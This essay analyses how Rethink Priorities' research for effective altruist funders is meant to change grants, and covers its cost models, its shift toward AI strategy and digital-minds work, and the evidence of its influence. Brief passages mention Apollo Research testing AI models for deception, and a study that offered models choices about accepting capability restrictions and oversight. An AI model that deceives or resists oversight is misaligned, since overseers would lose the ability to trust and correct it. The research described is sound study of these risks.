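# Rethink Priorities' theory of change as a research provider to effective altruist funders

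## How does Rethink Priorities say its research does good?

Rethink Priorities is a non-profit research organisation that Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018. It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Most of its work is for people who decide where charitable money should go. Its teams cover global health and development, animal welfare, surveys, and "worldview investigations", its name for questions such as how to compare one cause with another. It also has smaller projects on AI strategy and on AI systems that might be conscious.

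In *Five Years of Rethink Priorities*, founders Wildeford and Davis trace the idea to 2017. They had co-founded an organisation that texted new parents in India reminders to get their children vaccinated. They had also become convinced that the welfare of farmed and wild animals was very important, but they didn't know which ways of helping animals worked. Global health had a large body of evidence and good methods for weighing it, and they wanted to apply those methods to more neglected fields.

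The two of them started Rethink Priorities as a project of another charity, Rethink Charity, and it became a separate legal entity in July 2020. It had 16 staff by the end of that year and spent 72% of its time on animals (Rethink Priorities, 2020). By 2023 it had 70 core staff. Davis is now its sole chief executive. In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, Davis, kierangreig and colleagues (2025) estimate core spending of $5.75 million for 2025, count 84 clients that year, and set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. Its clients over time have included the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation, the charity evaluator GiveWell and, above all, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

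### From an undecided funder to better-spent money

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the good it aims to do. Research organisations are prone to bad ones. *Nailing the basics*, a forum post on theories of change, gives the bad example of a group whose plan amounts to reviewing the literature, finding insights that seem useful and publishing them. That plan doesn't explain why anyone would then behave differently.

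Rethink Priorities traces the effects of its research as far as the grants other organisations make. Its mission in 2020 was to "help funders make better grants" and to help other organisations do more good, and its internal motto was "good research is not enough". Davis and colleagues call it a "meta organization", meaning that it creates change through other organisations and does not work with beneficiaries directly. They think its advantage lies "upstream", where early decisions determine what happens later. They mostly report what the staff produced and what happened immediately afterwards, because the lives saved or the suffering averted come several steps later.

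In rough outline, the process begins with a funder that is unsure where its money should go. Somebody picks a question whose answer bears on that choice, and researchers answer it and explain the answer to the funder. The funder then changes its view and moves the money to a use that does more good than the old one would have. If any step fails, even an excellent report can have almost no effect.

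Research can only influence a funder who is still undecided, and Rethink Priorities has overlooked this in the past. In 2019 its Rethink Grants project publicly assessed the case for funding a group named Donational. Wildeford and Davis still think the quantitative work was rigorous, but there was "little to no demand" for it because nobody had worked out which donors would act on the result. They say their biggest early mistake was not planning, from the start of each project, which decision makers would use it and how to influence them.

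*Our research process* (Basnak, Gosnell and colleagues, 2023) explains how the global health team decides what question to answer. A client usually sends a brief, and the researchers ask what decision the report should help with, which is often simply whether something is worth funding. They push back if the brief doesn't fit that decision. One client wanted to know how much philanthropists were spending on a cause. The researchers suggested also counting money from other sources, because the philanthropic total alone could have made the cause look neglected even if governments were already paying for it.

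The average project took about 60% of two researchers' time for five weeks. In the first week, the team meets the client, lists what might go wrong, contacts experts and shares rough first impressions. Over the next two weeks, it reads, conducts interviews, writes a draft and discusses it with the client. In the last two weeks, it builds quantitative models, writes a section on what remains uncertain, and prepares a final draft, which it also discusses with the client. The researchers are generalists working to a deadline, and they can miss things. One of them conceded in the comments that internal review would probably not catch a poor choice of interviewees unless the reviewer was well connected in the field.

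Rethink Priorities also puts a good deal of effort into explaining its results. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Wildeford (2023) counted presenting findings and answering clients' follow-up questions among the most important parts of the work. Decision makers the organisation interviewed in 2020 had asked for more communication and clearer summaries. Five years later, Davis and colleagues listed among the year's lessons that rigorous research has limited influence without outreach and the right partners.

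A funder may understand a report and still not change its grants. The research may confirm what the funder already believed, as in Wildeford's example of an area that looked unpromising both before and after study. That is useful to know, but it doesn't move any money. A funder may also agree with a report but struggle to act on it, because leaving a programme can require exit grants and staff changes, and entering a new one can require finding or even building an organisation to run it. Sometimes the funder does move money but would have done so anyway. The value of the research therefore depends on its counterfactual influence, the difference between what the funder did and what it would have done without the research. In practice, a report often leads the funder to make a decision a year or two earlier than it otherwise would have.

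Even then the advice can be wrong, especially when the two options look similar, because a small error in either estimate can reverse their order. Moving a funder between two good charities leaves much less room for error than moving it from a very weak programme to a strong one, and the study may do net harm.

### Commissioned and independent research

Clients request and pay for commissioned research, which often goes unpublished. The global health team does mostly this kind of work. It completed 12 commissions in 2025 and, according to Davis and colleagues, operated primarily as a "research consultancy". Wildeford roughly guessed that the whole organisation produced more than 100 pieces of work in 2022, of which it had published less than half by the following summer, partly because clients wanted confidentiality and partly because their fees did not cover preparing a public version.

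One commission shows how the research is meant to do good. *How Rethink Priorities’ Research could inform your grantmaking* (kierangreig, Wildeford and Davis, 2023), a pitch to grantmakers, describes a "significant funder" that was considering a grant to Family Empowerment Media, a non-profit that uses radio to help people make informed decisions about family planning. The funder asked Rethink Priorities to look further into the group. The researchers analysed its work and cost-effectiveness to help judge whether it did as much good as the other organisations in the funder's portfolio. That is the right comparison because money given to one grantee can't go to another.

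kierangreig and colleagues describe research on a well-chosen question for an undecided funder, but they do not name the funder or say what the research concluded about the charity or what happened to the grant, so a reader cannot tell whether the analysis changed anything. Family Empowerment Media later became a client itself and had Rethink Priorities review its thinking about a possible new area of work. Its executive director, Anna Christina Thorsheim, writes in a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' *Global Health & Development* page that this input "directly impacted our decision". That is decent evidence about the charity's own choice, but it doesn't show what the earlier funder did.

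In independent research, Rethink Priorities chooses the question and pays for the work with donations or general grants. The global health team spent only 5–10% of its time on independent research in 2025 and wants to reach 20% in 2026. Davis and colleagues attribute the low share to heavy demand for commissions, which cover their own costs but leave no spare money for exploring. A typical independent project in global health takes about four weeks and costs $30,000–$60,000. One project from 2025 was a guide for donors on responding to the pause in US foreign aid, a question that arose suddenly in January.

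The case for doing more independent research is that clients rarely commission work on the largest questions. Unlike commissioned work, though, independent research doesn't start with a decision to inform, so researchers have to find one. Answering a reader in 2020, Davis sorted possible research into big considerations, new charities or interventions, and analysis meant to shift a pending grant. Big considerations include moral weight, a number for how much the welfare of one kind of being, such as a shrimp, counts against that of another, such as a human. Davis thought big considerations were by far the hardest to connect to anyone's changed behaviour, sometimes even after the work was finished. They could also change a whole portfolio. Wildeford says that the organisation's research on invertebrates led to new grants that would probably not have happened otherwise, but only after three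 years of work.

The two are hard to separate, because a funder can pay for a whole programme of research without ordering each report. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.25 million over two years for Rethink Priorities' farm animal research. Its stated reason matches Rethink Priorities' own theory of change. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Farm Animal Welfare Research Support (2023)* reproduces that reason, which was that better research would help Open Philanthropy and other funders "decide which future opportunities to support".

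### Routes that do not run through a research report

Surveys often inform a different kind of decision, such as how an advocacy group words its message or which campaign it runs. The survey team polls the public, tests messages and interviews experts, mostly on private commissions. In 2020, an anonymous lobbying organisation used the team's polling and message tests to try to get legislation passed. A campaign can fail even when the survey behind it is sound.

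Advising donors involves fewer steps between research and impact. Rethink Priorities offers free calls to people who want help with their giving, and in late 2025 it began a trial of personalised advice based on research it has already done. Advising each additional donor costs little, but the sum at stake is also small unless the donor is rich.

Through convening, the organisation tries to get groups that already work on a problem to agree on a plan. The animal welfare team hosted 26 organisations at a strategy forum in 2025 and helped 18 to draw up a roadmap for fish welfare in Europe. This doesn't require any funder to change its mind, but somebody has to carry out the plan. Davis and colleagues say the team will move further towards convening in 2026.

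The organisation has also incubated new groups based on its own research, including the Insect Institute, and it provides fiscal sponsorship, giving other projects a legal home, payroll and administration for a fee. Davis and colleagues list eight sponsored projects for 2025 and forecast that they would spend $7.7 million in total, more than the organisation's own core spending. Sponsorship mainly adds speed, so its value depends on how easily a project could have found another sponsor. Owain Evans, who directs the sponsored AI research group Truthful AI, thinks finding one would have taken considerable time, "if that had been possible at all".

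### What a study costs and what it has to achieve

In 2023 Wildeford put the price of a typical short research project at $20,000–$40,000 and of an in-depth one at $70,000–$100,000. Adding one researcher for a year cost about $174,000, made up as follows:

| Part of the cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Salary (median) | $87,000 |
| Taxes, benefits, equipment, travel and similar | $28,000 |
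| Extra operations | $31,000 |
| Extra management | $28,000 |

These figures are reasonably consistent. The average global health project used about six researcher-weeks. At $174,000 a year, that comes to $20,000, the bottom of the range for a short project. The price of an in-depth study covers five to seven months of one person's time.

AI may change the cost of research. In August 2026 Rethink Priorities was advertising for an "AI Integration Lead" to test where AI can reliably help with its research and operations, and to build the tools that work. If desk research became cheaper, a study would need to do less good to justify its cost, but funders would be no more willing to act on the result.

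Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study costs $100,000 and informs a decision about $5 million, and that the alternative use of the money would do 30% more good. If the study changes the decision, the gain is 30% of $5 million, or as much good as another $1.5 million would have done in the original use. The study breaks even if it has about a 6.7% chance of changing the decision. With a 10% chance it is worth $150,000, which is more than it costs, but with a 5% chance it is worth only $75,000.

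The required chance is low for large decisions, and it drops to 2% if the study costs $30,000. But if the decision concerns $500,000 instead of $5 million, the $100,000 study needs a 67% chance of changing it, which hardly any study has. Only changes that wouldn't have happened without the study count. If a funder has a 10% chance of switching after reading the report, but would have switched anyway in half of those cases, the true chance is 5%, and a $100,000 study of a $5 million decision would lose money on average.

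The organisation has its own version of this sum, Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*, to which the 2023 pitch directs prospective clients. It measures good in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where averting one DALY means saving roughly one year of healthy life. Leaving aside some refinements, the calculation is:

DALYs gained = M × s × p × (1/new cost − 1/old cost) × y

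Here M is the money the funder spends in a year, and s is the share of it that is open to change. The old and new costs are what the funder pays to avert one DALY before and after taking the advice. The chance that a report changes the funder's behaviour, p, is the product of three guessed probabilities: that Rethink Priorities finds such a funder to work with, that the research recommends a change, and that the funder follows the recommendation. The years of counterfactual credit, y, are how long the funder would otherwise have taken to make the same change. Dividing the cost of the project by the DALYs averted gives a cost per DALY, which a donor can compare with the cost per DALY of giving to a good charity.

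In one published example, a funder has $1 million a year, all of it open to change, and spends $1,000 per DALY averted when it could spend $100. The research has a 90% chance of recommending a change, the funder has a 30% chance of following the recommendation, and the research is credited with one year of the improved spending. The project costs about $115,000, including three months of one person's time to find the funder. The formula gives 2,430 DALYs. Rethink Priorities arrives at 2,262, or about $50 per DALY, after allowing for a 1% chance that the advice points the wrong way and, apparently, a 5% chance of never finding the funder. The same post reports that GiveWell estimates $50–$100 per DALY for the charities it recommends, so the research would be about as good a use of money as the best of them.

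The result depends heavily on that 30%. If it were halved, the cost would double to about $100 per DALY. If it were any lower, the money would have done more good if the donor had given it directly to GiveWell's charities. Halving the years of credit has the same effect. Rethink Priorities singles out these two inputs as both important and hard to estimate, and warns that even a funder's own account of what it would have done otherwise need not be taken literally. The model also works well only for research that compares the cost-effectiveness of interventions, so it doesn't suit much of the independent work.

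The gain from research depends on the gap in cost-effectiveness between the old use of a funder's money and the new one, so improving a mediocre funder's spending can be worth more than improving a good funder's. In an animal welfare example, research costs $1.64 per DALY when it moves a funder from $20 to $10 per DALY, and $2.46 when it moves one from $6 to $5. Rethink Priorities' *Global Health and Development Department Impact Update* (2024) accordingly announced a search for more clients among traditional foundations, national and international funding bodies and individual donors. It describes traditional foundations as choosing projects by region or type of intervention. Persuading such a funder would bring a bigger gain, but the chance that it acts on a finding about cost-effectiveness is probably well below 30%.

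## How did its work move toward AI governance and digital minds?

In 2020 Rethink Priorities spent most of its research time on animals. By July 2023, two of the five focus areas that Wildeford listed were "AI governance and strategy" and "existential security", which means protecting humanity from extinction or permanent collapse. He oversaw both. The Existential Security team's main job was to start new organisations, and he expected it to spend about $900,000 on that in 2024, compared with roughly $150,000 for similar work on animals.

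Rethink Priorities' interest in digital minds, AI systems that might be conscious or matter morally for their own sake, came from its effort to compare causes. Wildeford admitted in 2023 to feeling "a lot of cluelessness" about such comparisons and said the organisation had hired its Worldview Investigations Team to work on them. That team studies which animals are sentient and how much their welfare counts. It now asks the same questions about AI systems, because a funder who takes the welfare of shrimp seriously has some reason to consider the welfare of AI systems too.

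### The AI policy team leaves and a new one starts

The AI Governance and Strategy team grew into the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI standards, international governance and controls on AI chips. According to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS offers decision-makers long research projects with concrete recommendations and quick briefings on urgent questions.

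Rethink Priorities announced that Davis would become sole chief executive while Wildeford concentrated on AI projects and continued as IAPS's "Chief Advisory Executive". It cited the organisation's room for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. The change took place by about the start of 2025, Davis's first full year alone in the job.

In November 2025 Davis and colleagues expected IAPS to become a fully separate entity in 2026. It isn't clear whether that has happened. On its undated *Governance* page, IAPS still names Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor and says it is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board.

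The same plans included a new AI Strategy team, and a forum reader asked why the organisation was restarting an AI team just after spinning one out. Davis answered that both sides had thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different operational support. He said there was plenty of AI work besides "DC-centered AI policy", and that Rethink Priorities might be better placed to incubate new groups and explore new lines of research.

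That is a reasonable division of labour, though the two overlap on paper because the new team also intends to advise governments on AI governance. Its emphasis on starting new projects makes it look more like the Existential Security team of 2023 than the team that became IAPS. It offers funders a map of neglected work in AI safety, short memos on questions such as which tests of AI models to develop, and help setting up organisations to fill the gaps. One possible project is an institution through which AI companies would share safety information.

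The team has been slow to form. kierangreig (2025), in *kierangreig's Quick takes*, invited expressions of interest from analysts in November, and in late January 2026 he was still advertising for someone to lead it. Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead* advert listed a salary of $120,000–$200,000 a year and closed on 8 February. There has been little public sign of research from the team since then.

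The AI Cognition Initiative, which combines work on digital minds and on how AI systems make decisions, has produced much more. *Digital Minds in 2025*, an outside review of the field, lists the initiative's launch among that year's events. In *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues present the launch as the culmination of months of work on a single project, the Digital Consciousness Model.

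### How the Digital Consciousness Model combines rival theories

Researchers disagree about what makes a system conscious, so a verdict based on one theory will persuade mainly people who already accept that theory. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) instead judge the same evidence from 13 "stances" and average the answers. They define consciousness as subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system.

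Some of the stances are scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for instance, links consciousness to a central store of information that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes. Others are looser, such as the view that a system is more likely to be conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person.

The model has three main layers. The bottom layer has 206 indicators, such as whether the system consists mainly of carbon-based molecules or how well it solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as biological similarity and intelligence, often through 70 narrower subfeatures. Each stance treats some of the features as evidence for or against consciousness.

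Two settings determine how much a feature matters to a stance. "Support" is how much more common the feature is among conscious systems than among unconscious ones. "Demandingness" is how rare it is among unconscious systems. Together they produce a likelihood ratio, the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds of consciousness. If a feature has strong support and high demandingness, finding it multiplies the odds by about 6.7, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.3. If it has strong support but unconscious systems usually have it too, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while its absence multiplies them by 0.14.

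The researchers asked 16 experts how likely the large language models (LLMs) of 2024 were to have each indicator, but only six answered every question. Two experts assessed chickens, and the researchers filled in the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts. They then ran their model on hundreds of simulated sets of indicators. If the experts gave an indicator an 80% chance, it was present in about 80% of the runs.

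Every system started with the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six. Another 13 experts rated the plausibility of the stances, and the researchers used the ratings as weights in a second version of the average:

| System | Median probability, equal weights | Median probability, expert weights | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
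| 2024 LLMs | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The evidence therefore counts against consciousness in the LLMs, but not by very much, and far less than it does for ELIZA. (ELIZA's median of 0.006 actually implies a ratio nearer 0.03.)

Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the 0.08 as the actual probability that LLMs are conscious. They chose the prior of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they don't claim it is correct. Applying the ratio of 0.43 to a prior of 50% would give about 30%, and applying it to a prior of 1% would give about 0.4%. These figures are rough because the ratio comes from an average over stances. The researchers are more confident in the order of the four systems, which stayed the same under every prior they tried.

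The results also varied widely between stances, which the average doesn't show. The probability for LLMs was 0.02 on the stance based on analogies with living organisms and 0.57 on the one based on cognitive complexity. The evidence raised the probability for LLMs above the prior on only four stances. Chickens scored higher than LLMs on every stance except cognitive complexity and resemblance to a person. A funder choosing between chickens and AI systems would therefore learn more from asking which stances it believes than from the averages.

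There are good reasons for caution about the method as well:

- The model treats indicators as independent pieces of evidence once the feature above them is fixed. Several of them may reflect one underlying ability, in which case the model counts that ability more than once.
- Some indicators depend on theory. Whether an LLM "prefers" certain activities depends partly on what the expert thinks a preference is, and that opinion may go along with the expert's views on machine consciousness.
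- The 13 stances leave out several known theories and any that nobody has thought of yet.

The model also can't be tested against known answers. Shiller and colleagues are somewhat reassured by its sensible results for familiar cases, and explain that humans score only 0.85 partly because the model leaves out people's first-hand knowledge of their own consciousness. But separating humans from ELIZA is an easy test, especially when the researchers supplied the answers for both.

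The results are also out of date because they exclude newer reasoning models, although one of the "2024" examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025. *The Economist* used the same model and indicators for an article in August 2026, with newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. The model will probably be most useful to AI companies and regulators if it is run repeatedly like this, because they could see whether the evidence is getting stronger and which design changes are responsible.

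### How many digital minds might there be?

If AI systems can matter morally, a funder also needs some idea of how many there will be. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates the number of systems that look like candidates for moral concern, without addressing whether they are conscious. He identifies candidates by five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system doesn't need all five to count.

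A system scores 1, 2 or 3 on each trait, and its "mindedness" is the square of its total score divided by 225, the highest possible square. He squares the total because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. A virtual friend, for example, scores 3 on four traits and 2 on its ability to act in an environment. Its total is 14, so its mindedness is 14² / 225, or about 0.87.

Shiller then makes two separate estimates. The first is based on guesses about how many people would adopt digital minds for each possible use, such as friends, therapists, secretaries and game characters. The second is based on a projection of the supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share of their computing power will run digital minds. That share is 0.01% in the moderate scenario and 0.1% in the optimistic one, which also assumes faster growth in computing power.

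| Year | Based on uses, median | Based on uses, 97.5th percentile | Based on chips, moderate | Based on chips, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

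Shiller says in his executive summary that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but in the abstract he says only that there could be hundreds of millions by 2050. The early-2030s figure fits the medians for 2035 much better than those for 2030, when the use-based median is below five million. The uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

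At the median, most digital minds are sociable consumer products, so the total depends largely on how comfortable people are with person-like AI. The mean depends more on unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of simulated people or AI office workers. Robots are a small part of the total by either measure. Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be the main limit, because there should be enough of it for most of the uses people want.

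Some of the counting rules are debatable. He treats the uses as separate markets, though one system could be somebody's secretary, therapist and friend, and he ignores minds that companies create but nobody really uses. The makers of companion services such as Replika already claim millions of users, but he thinks most of the characters lack the memory and consistency of a full digital mind. The count for 2030 will therefore depend heavily on how strictly one applies the traits.

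The estimate gives funders a reason to think the cause could become large within a decade or two, and a list of what to watch. Multiplying its numbers by the 8% from the Digital Consciousness Model would not give a sound expected number of conscious AIs, because Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the 8% and the traits in the count are mostly matters of appearance.

### Attitudes to risk, and surveys of AI users

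The research on risk attitudes is useful even to people who don't think about AI welfare. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. An AI agent that manages that person's money has to make such choices, and its developer has to decide whose attitude to risk it should follow.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* is a set of three papers by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán. It is listed in *Research Publications*, apparently the AI Cognition Initiative's own list of its work. The papers cover the relationship between users and their AI agents, how far developers share responsibility for risky choices, and ways of fitting an agent to its user, such as having it imitate the user's past choices. For 2026 the initiative planned to measure the risk attitudes of AI systems and test whether those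 attitudes shift with context, for instance when a system deals with more risk-seeking agents.

That plan could run into a difficulty raised by a paper on the same list. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Luhan Mikaelson, Derek Shiller and Hayley Clatterbuck gave eight models choices that involved losing resources, accepting restrictions on their capabilities or coming under more oversight. Of the 48 combinations they analysed, only five (10.4%) showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off. The study didn't test attitudes to risk directly, but if a model's preferences are this unstable, a score for its attitude to risk may reflect the wording of the test more than how the model will behave for a customer.

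Shiller also contributed two shorter pieces relevant to the consciousness research. In one, he doubts that current evidence shows language models can reliably introspect, which is a reason not to rely on what they report about themselves. In the other, he warns that growing secrecy at AI companies may prevent outside experts from examining the systems whose moral status they are supposed to judge.

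The survey team has a more conventional role. With support from Open Philanthropy, it ran a series of surveys and expert interviews in 2025 on how LLM use is changing and what effects it has. The team covered the general public, workers in relevant industries and especially heavy users. A grantmaker could use such surveys to see whether the effects it worries about are already visible, and among whom. Davis and colleagues describe the project but report no findings, so we can't judge from their account what Open Philanthropy learned. They also sought $50,000–$200,000 for surveys on how different audiences understand digital minds and how best to communicate about them.

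### How far has the money moved?

In the core budget, the shift to AI is much smaller than the list of new teams suggests. Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* gives these figures:

| Area | Estimated 2025 expenses | Room for more funding to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | $2,185,000 |
| Global health and development | $1,035,000 | $1,785,000 |
| Worldview investigations | $825,000 | $2,000,000 |
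| Surveys and data analysis | $355,000 | $305,000 |
| AI Strategy | $25,000 | $525,000 |
| Core operations | $1,915,000 | $2,500,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,750,000** | **$9,300,000** |

Animal welfare was still the largest research area, at 28% of expenses, while AI Strategy accounted for 0.4%. Worldview investigations accounted for 14%, but that included comparing causes and other work unrelated to AI, so adding its share to AI Strategy's overstates the core organisation's spending on AI outside its surveys. The fundraising targets put more weight on AI. The organisation thought AI Strategy could use 21 times its 2025 spending, compared with 1.4 times for animal welfare.

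These figures leave out IAPS, where most of the AI governance work had gone. Open Philanthropy recommended a general support grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS and another of $828,049 in April 2024. Together the grants total more than twice what Rethink Priorities spent on animal welfare in 2025, though they may have covered more than one year. Core spending fell from about $6.8 million in 2022 to $5.75 million in 2025, probably in part because the accounts no longer included IAPS.

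The table also leaves out the sponsored projects, whose forecast spending is about $7.7 million. Several work on AI. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and examined two of OpenAI's models before their release in 2025. Truthful AI studies how language models pick up harmful behaviour in training. The Vista Institute for AI Policy and the Centre for AI Security and Access work on AI policy. Other sponsored projects do quite different work, such as helping management consultants change careers, and Davis and colleagues don't break down the total. AI may well account for most of it, but Rethink Priorities administers this money for other people's research, so it shouldn't count as a change in what its own researchers study.

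### Conviction or available money?

In 2023, Wildeford considered AI an urgent and large threat, even compared with other risks to humanity's survival, and ranked work on it above animal welfare. He also thought AI risk work was "surprisingly underfunded", a view he had not held a year earlier. If he was right, the AI teams were not simply going where money was plentiful.

In the same session, though, a reader asked whether donors set the organisation's priorities, and he replied that it has to "follow the money" like nearly any other. Most of its funds were restricted, meaning donors had tied them to a project or cause. He saw some benefit in this as an independent check on the organisation's judgement, but worried that it would influence the work more than an assessment of impact would justify. For AI governance, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a founder believed in the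 work and a large funder that also believed in it soon paid for much of it.

In 2024, Good Ventures, the main funder of grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work in these areas over the previous 18 months. Rethink Priorities found other funders and continued its work on invertebrates. In late 2025, it expected to spend about $915,000 on this work by the end of 2026, all of it from donations designated for invertebrates. Hannah Tookey of the animal welfare team explained that unrestricted money was scarce and that several of the donors who gave it had other preferences.

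One commenter on the EA Forum suggested that the same change at Good Ventures had also cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for research on digital sentience. The commenter called this speculative, gave no amount, and added that the organisation had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. Davis and colleagues don't mention such a loss in their 2025 results, so it remains unconfirmed.

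If the commenter is right, Rethink Priorities' work on digital minds grew while an important source of money was shrinking, which would suggest that the organization acted out of conviction. Better evidence of conviction is that Rethink Priorities says it began its early research on digital consciousness with unrestricted funds, which its leaders control most. Other donors have since become interested. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund launched a Digital Sentience Consortium, which could in principle replace some of the funding that Good Ventures no longer provides.

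Rethink Priorities also formed its AI Strategy team before the funding for it arrived. At the end of September 2025, the team had $15,000 in restricted assets, not enough to employ one analyst for a year. Davis and colleagues expected many new major donors to start exploring effective giving in 2026, so they may have been anticipating money as well as following their own judgement. Worldview investigations, where most of the digital minds research took place, had $445,000, enough for about six and a half months at its 2025 rate of spending.

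## What shows that its research changed funders' decisions?

Most of the public evidence that funders acted on Rethink Priorities' research comes from Rethink Priorities itself, in the form of its own estimates and its users' answers to its questions. Funders also gave reasons for paying Rethink Priorities, but they mostly wrote these before the research existed. The best evidence would be a funder's own account, written afterwards, of what it had planned to do and why the research changed its mind, but there are very few such accounts.

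### The organisation's own figures

Davis and colleagues claim that in 2025 Rethink Priorities supported decision-makers "working with budgets involving hundreds of millions of dollars". In a shorter version, they explain that these are the programme budgets of large donors the global health team advised. A donor's budget is the most that advice could affect, and advice usually affects far less. Suppose a foundation with $200 million a year asks whether to renew a $2 million programme, and halves it because of the report. Rethink Priorities could truthfully say that it had supported a decision-maker with a $200 million budget, but its research would have changed how $1 million was spent.

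Another figure for 2025 is closer to actual grants. Davis and colleagues say the animal welfare team enabled major funders to "more confidently deploy almost $10 million in grants" for farmed animal advocacy in the EU. The extra confidence could have affected the decision if the funders were wavering. If the research raised the chance of the grants going ahead from, say, 90% to 95%, it moved about $500,000 on average. But a funder that had already made up its mind would also feel more confident after reading a supportive report. Davis and colleagues don't name the funders or say what they would otherwise have done.

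The organisation has published figures like these for years, with different verbs attached:

| Published | Amount | What Rethink Priorities says its work did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Several million dollars | "Moved" it towards better EU animal welfare strategies |
| Mid-2023 | Over $1 million | "Directly shaped" how European animal groups allocated it |
| Mid-2023 | Tens of millions of dollars | "Influenced" it over five years |
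| Late 2023 | Over $10 million | "Directly informed" grants of this size during 2023 |
| Late 2025 | Almost $10 million | Helped funders grant it "more confidently" |

The first two rows appear to describe the same work. Rethink Priorities (2021) reported moving several million dollars by advising dozens of European animal advocacy groups on EU policy. Its 2023 five-year review described similar conversations with dozens of groups but put the amount at over $1 million. One figure may include funders' grants while the other covers only the groups' own budgets, but neither figure comes with a calculation.

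The claim about 2023 is the most useful because it covers a single year and can be compared with costs. Rethink Priorities (2023) said its research had directly informed grants at least similar in size to its operating budget, "i.e., over $10M", in a year when it expected to spend about $11.4 million. That is roughly a dollar of grants per dollar of spending, which isn't impressive by the reasoning that applies to a single study. Even if the research had changed every grant, the new grants would have had to do more than twice as much good as the old ones to cover the cost of the research.

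In Rethink Priorities' favour, the $10 million is a minimum, and the organisation thought it was also influencing people in ways the figure missed. In addition, 23% of its spending that year went on AI, where much of the work was meant to inform governments and companies. A tenfold improvement in a grant, like the one in its published example, would easily meet the threshold, but nobody outside the organisation can check whether the improvements were that large.

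### Why Wildeford had no total

Rethink Priorities' five-year review put the funding its research had informed at "tens of millions" and invited readers to a question session with Wildeford. Soon afterwards, in July 2023, a reader asked him how much funding the research had informed, and he replied that he didn't have an answer.

His reasons are good. Rethink Priorities never makes the final decision on a grant, and how much it contributes varies a lot, so a fair total would have to count only the difference its advice made. Some of its advice makes a grant less likely, and it isn't obvious how to count money that a funder didn't spend. A dollar in one grant may also do far more good than a dollar in another. Much of the work starts after the funder has decided, and is meant to help the grant go as well as possible. The total also leaves out research that confirms a funder's view, and it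 may take years to include any money from research that opens up a new area.

The same problems apply to the figure of over $10 million that the organisation published later that year. Wildeford said staff had been listing the decisions they had contributed to and estimating their influence on each decision and its value, but following up was slow because there were so many. The later figure may have come from that exercise. The summary that contains it doesn't list the grants or subtract what funders would have done anyway.

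In its five-year review, Rethink Priorities said that early on it had put too few resources into measuring its influence, and that it had lacked the time to publish as much of its internal tracking as it had intended. It hired a Chief Strategy Analyst in 2022 as part of a greater focus on measurement.

In November 2025, Davis and colleagues said they were developing an evaluation system to track the later effects of the research and planned to present results in 2026. They also promised to publish their methods and discuss limitations and null results candidly, which would be more valuable than another total.

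The results don't appear to be public yet, and Rethink Priorities didn't mention them in its August 2026 update. It did advertise a webinar on measuring counterfactual impact, given by its economist Samara Mendez and by Melanie Basnak, who co-wrote the global health team's account of its research process and now works at Coefficient Giving. But the webinar was about how much credit fundraising organisations can claim for the donations they raise, which is the same problem Rethink Priorities faces with its own research.

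### Asking the people who use the research

Rethink Priorities' first target, set in *Our plans for 2019* (2018), was modest and easy to check. It aimed for at least four people or institutions, each granting at least $50,000 in 2019, to cite its research as a factor in their decisions. It also promised a yearly survey of large donors.

*Rethink Priorities Impact Survey* (Dullaghan, 2019) reported the first results. The organisation sent the survey to 110 funders and other decision-makers, and 47 replied. Of these, 27 said the research had changed their beliefs. Respondents credited it with influencing seven donations, prompting research in 13 cases and causing 22 other changes, mostly unspecified. The research hadn't led anyone to hire or to start a charity. Dullaghan doesn't give the size of the donations, so the survey can't show whether the organisation met its target.

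The 27 respondents are 57% of those who replied but only 25% of those the organisation asked, and people who had ignored the research were probably less likely to answer. Memory was also a problem, as five respondents said they had heard of climate change work that the organisation hadn't done, which Dullaghan had included as a decoy. He warns readers not to take the precise results too seriously.

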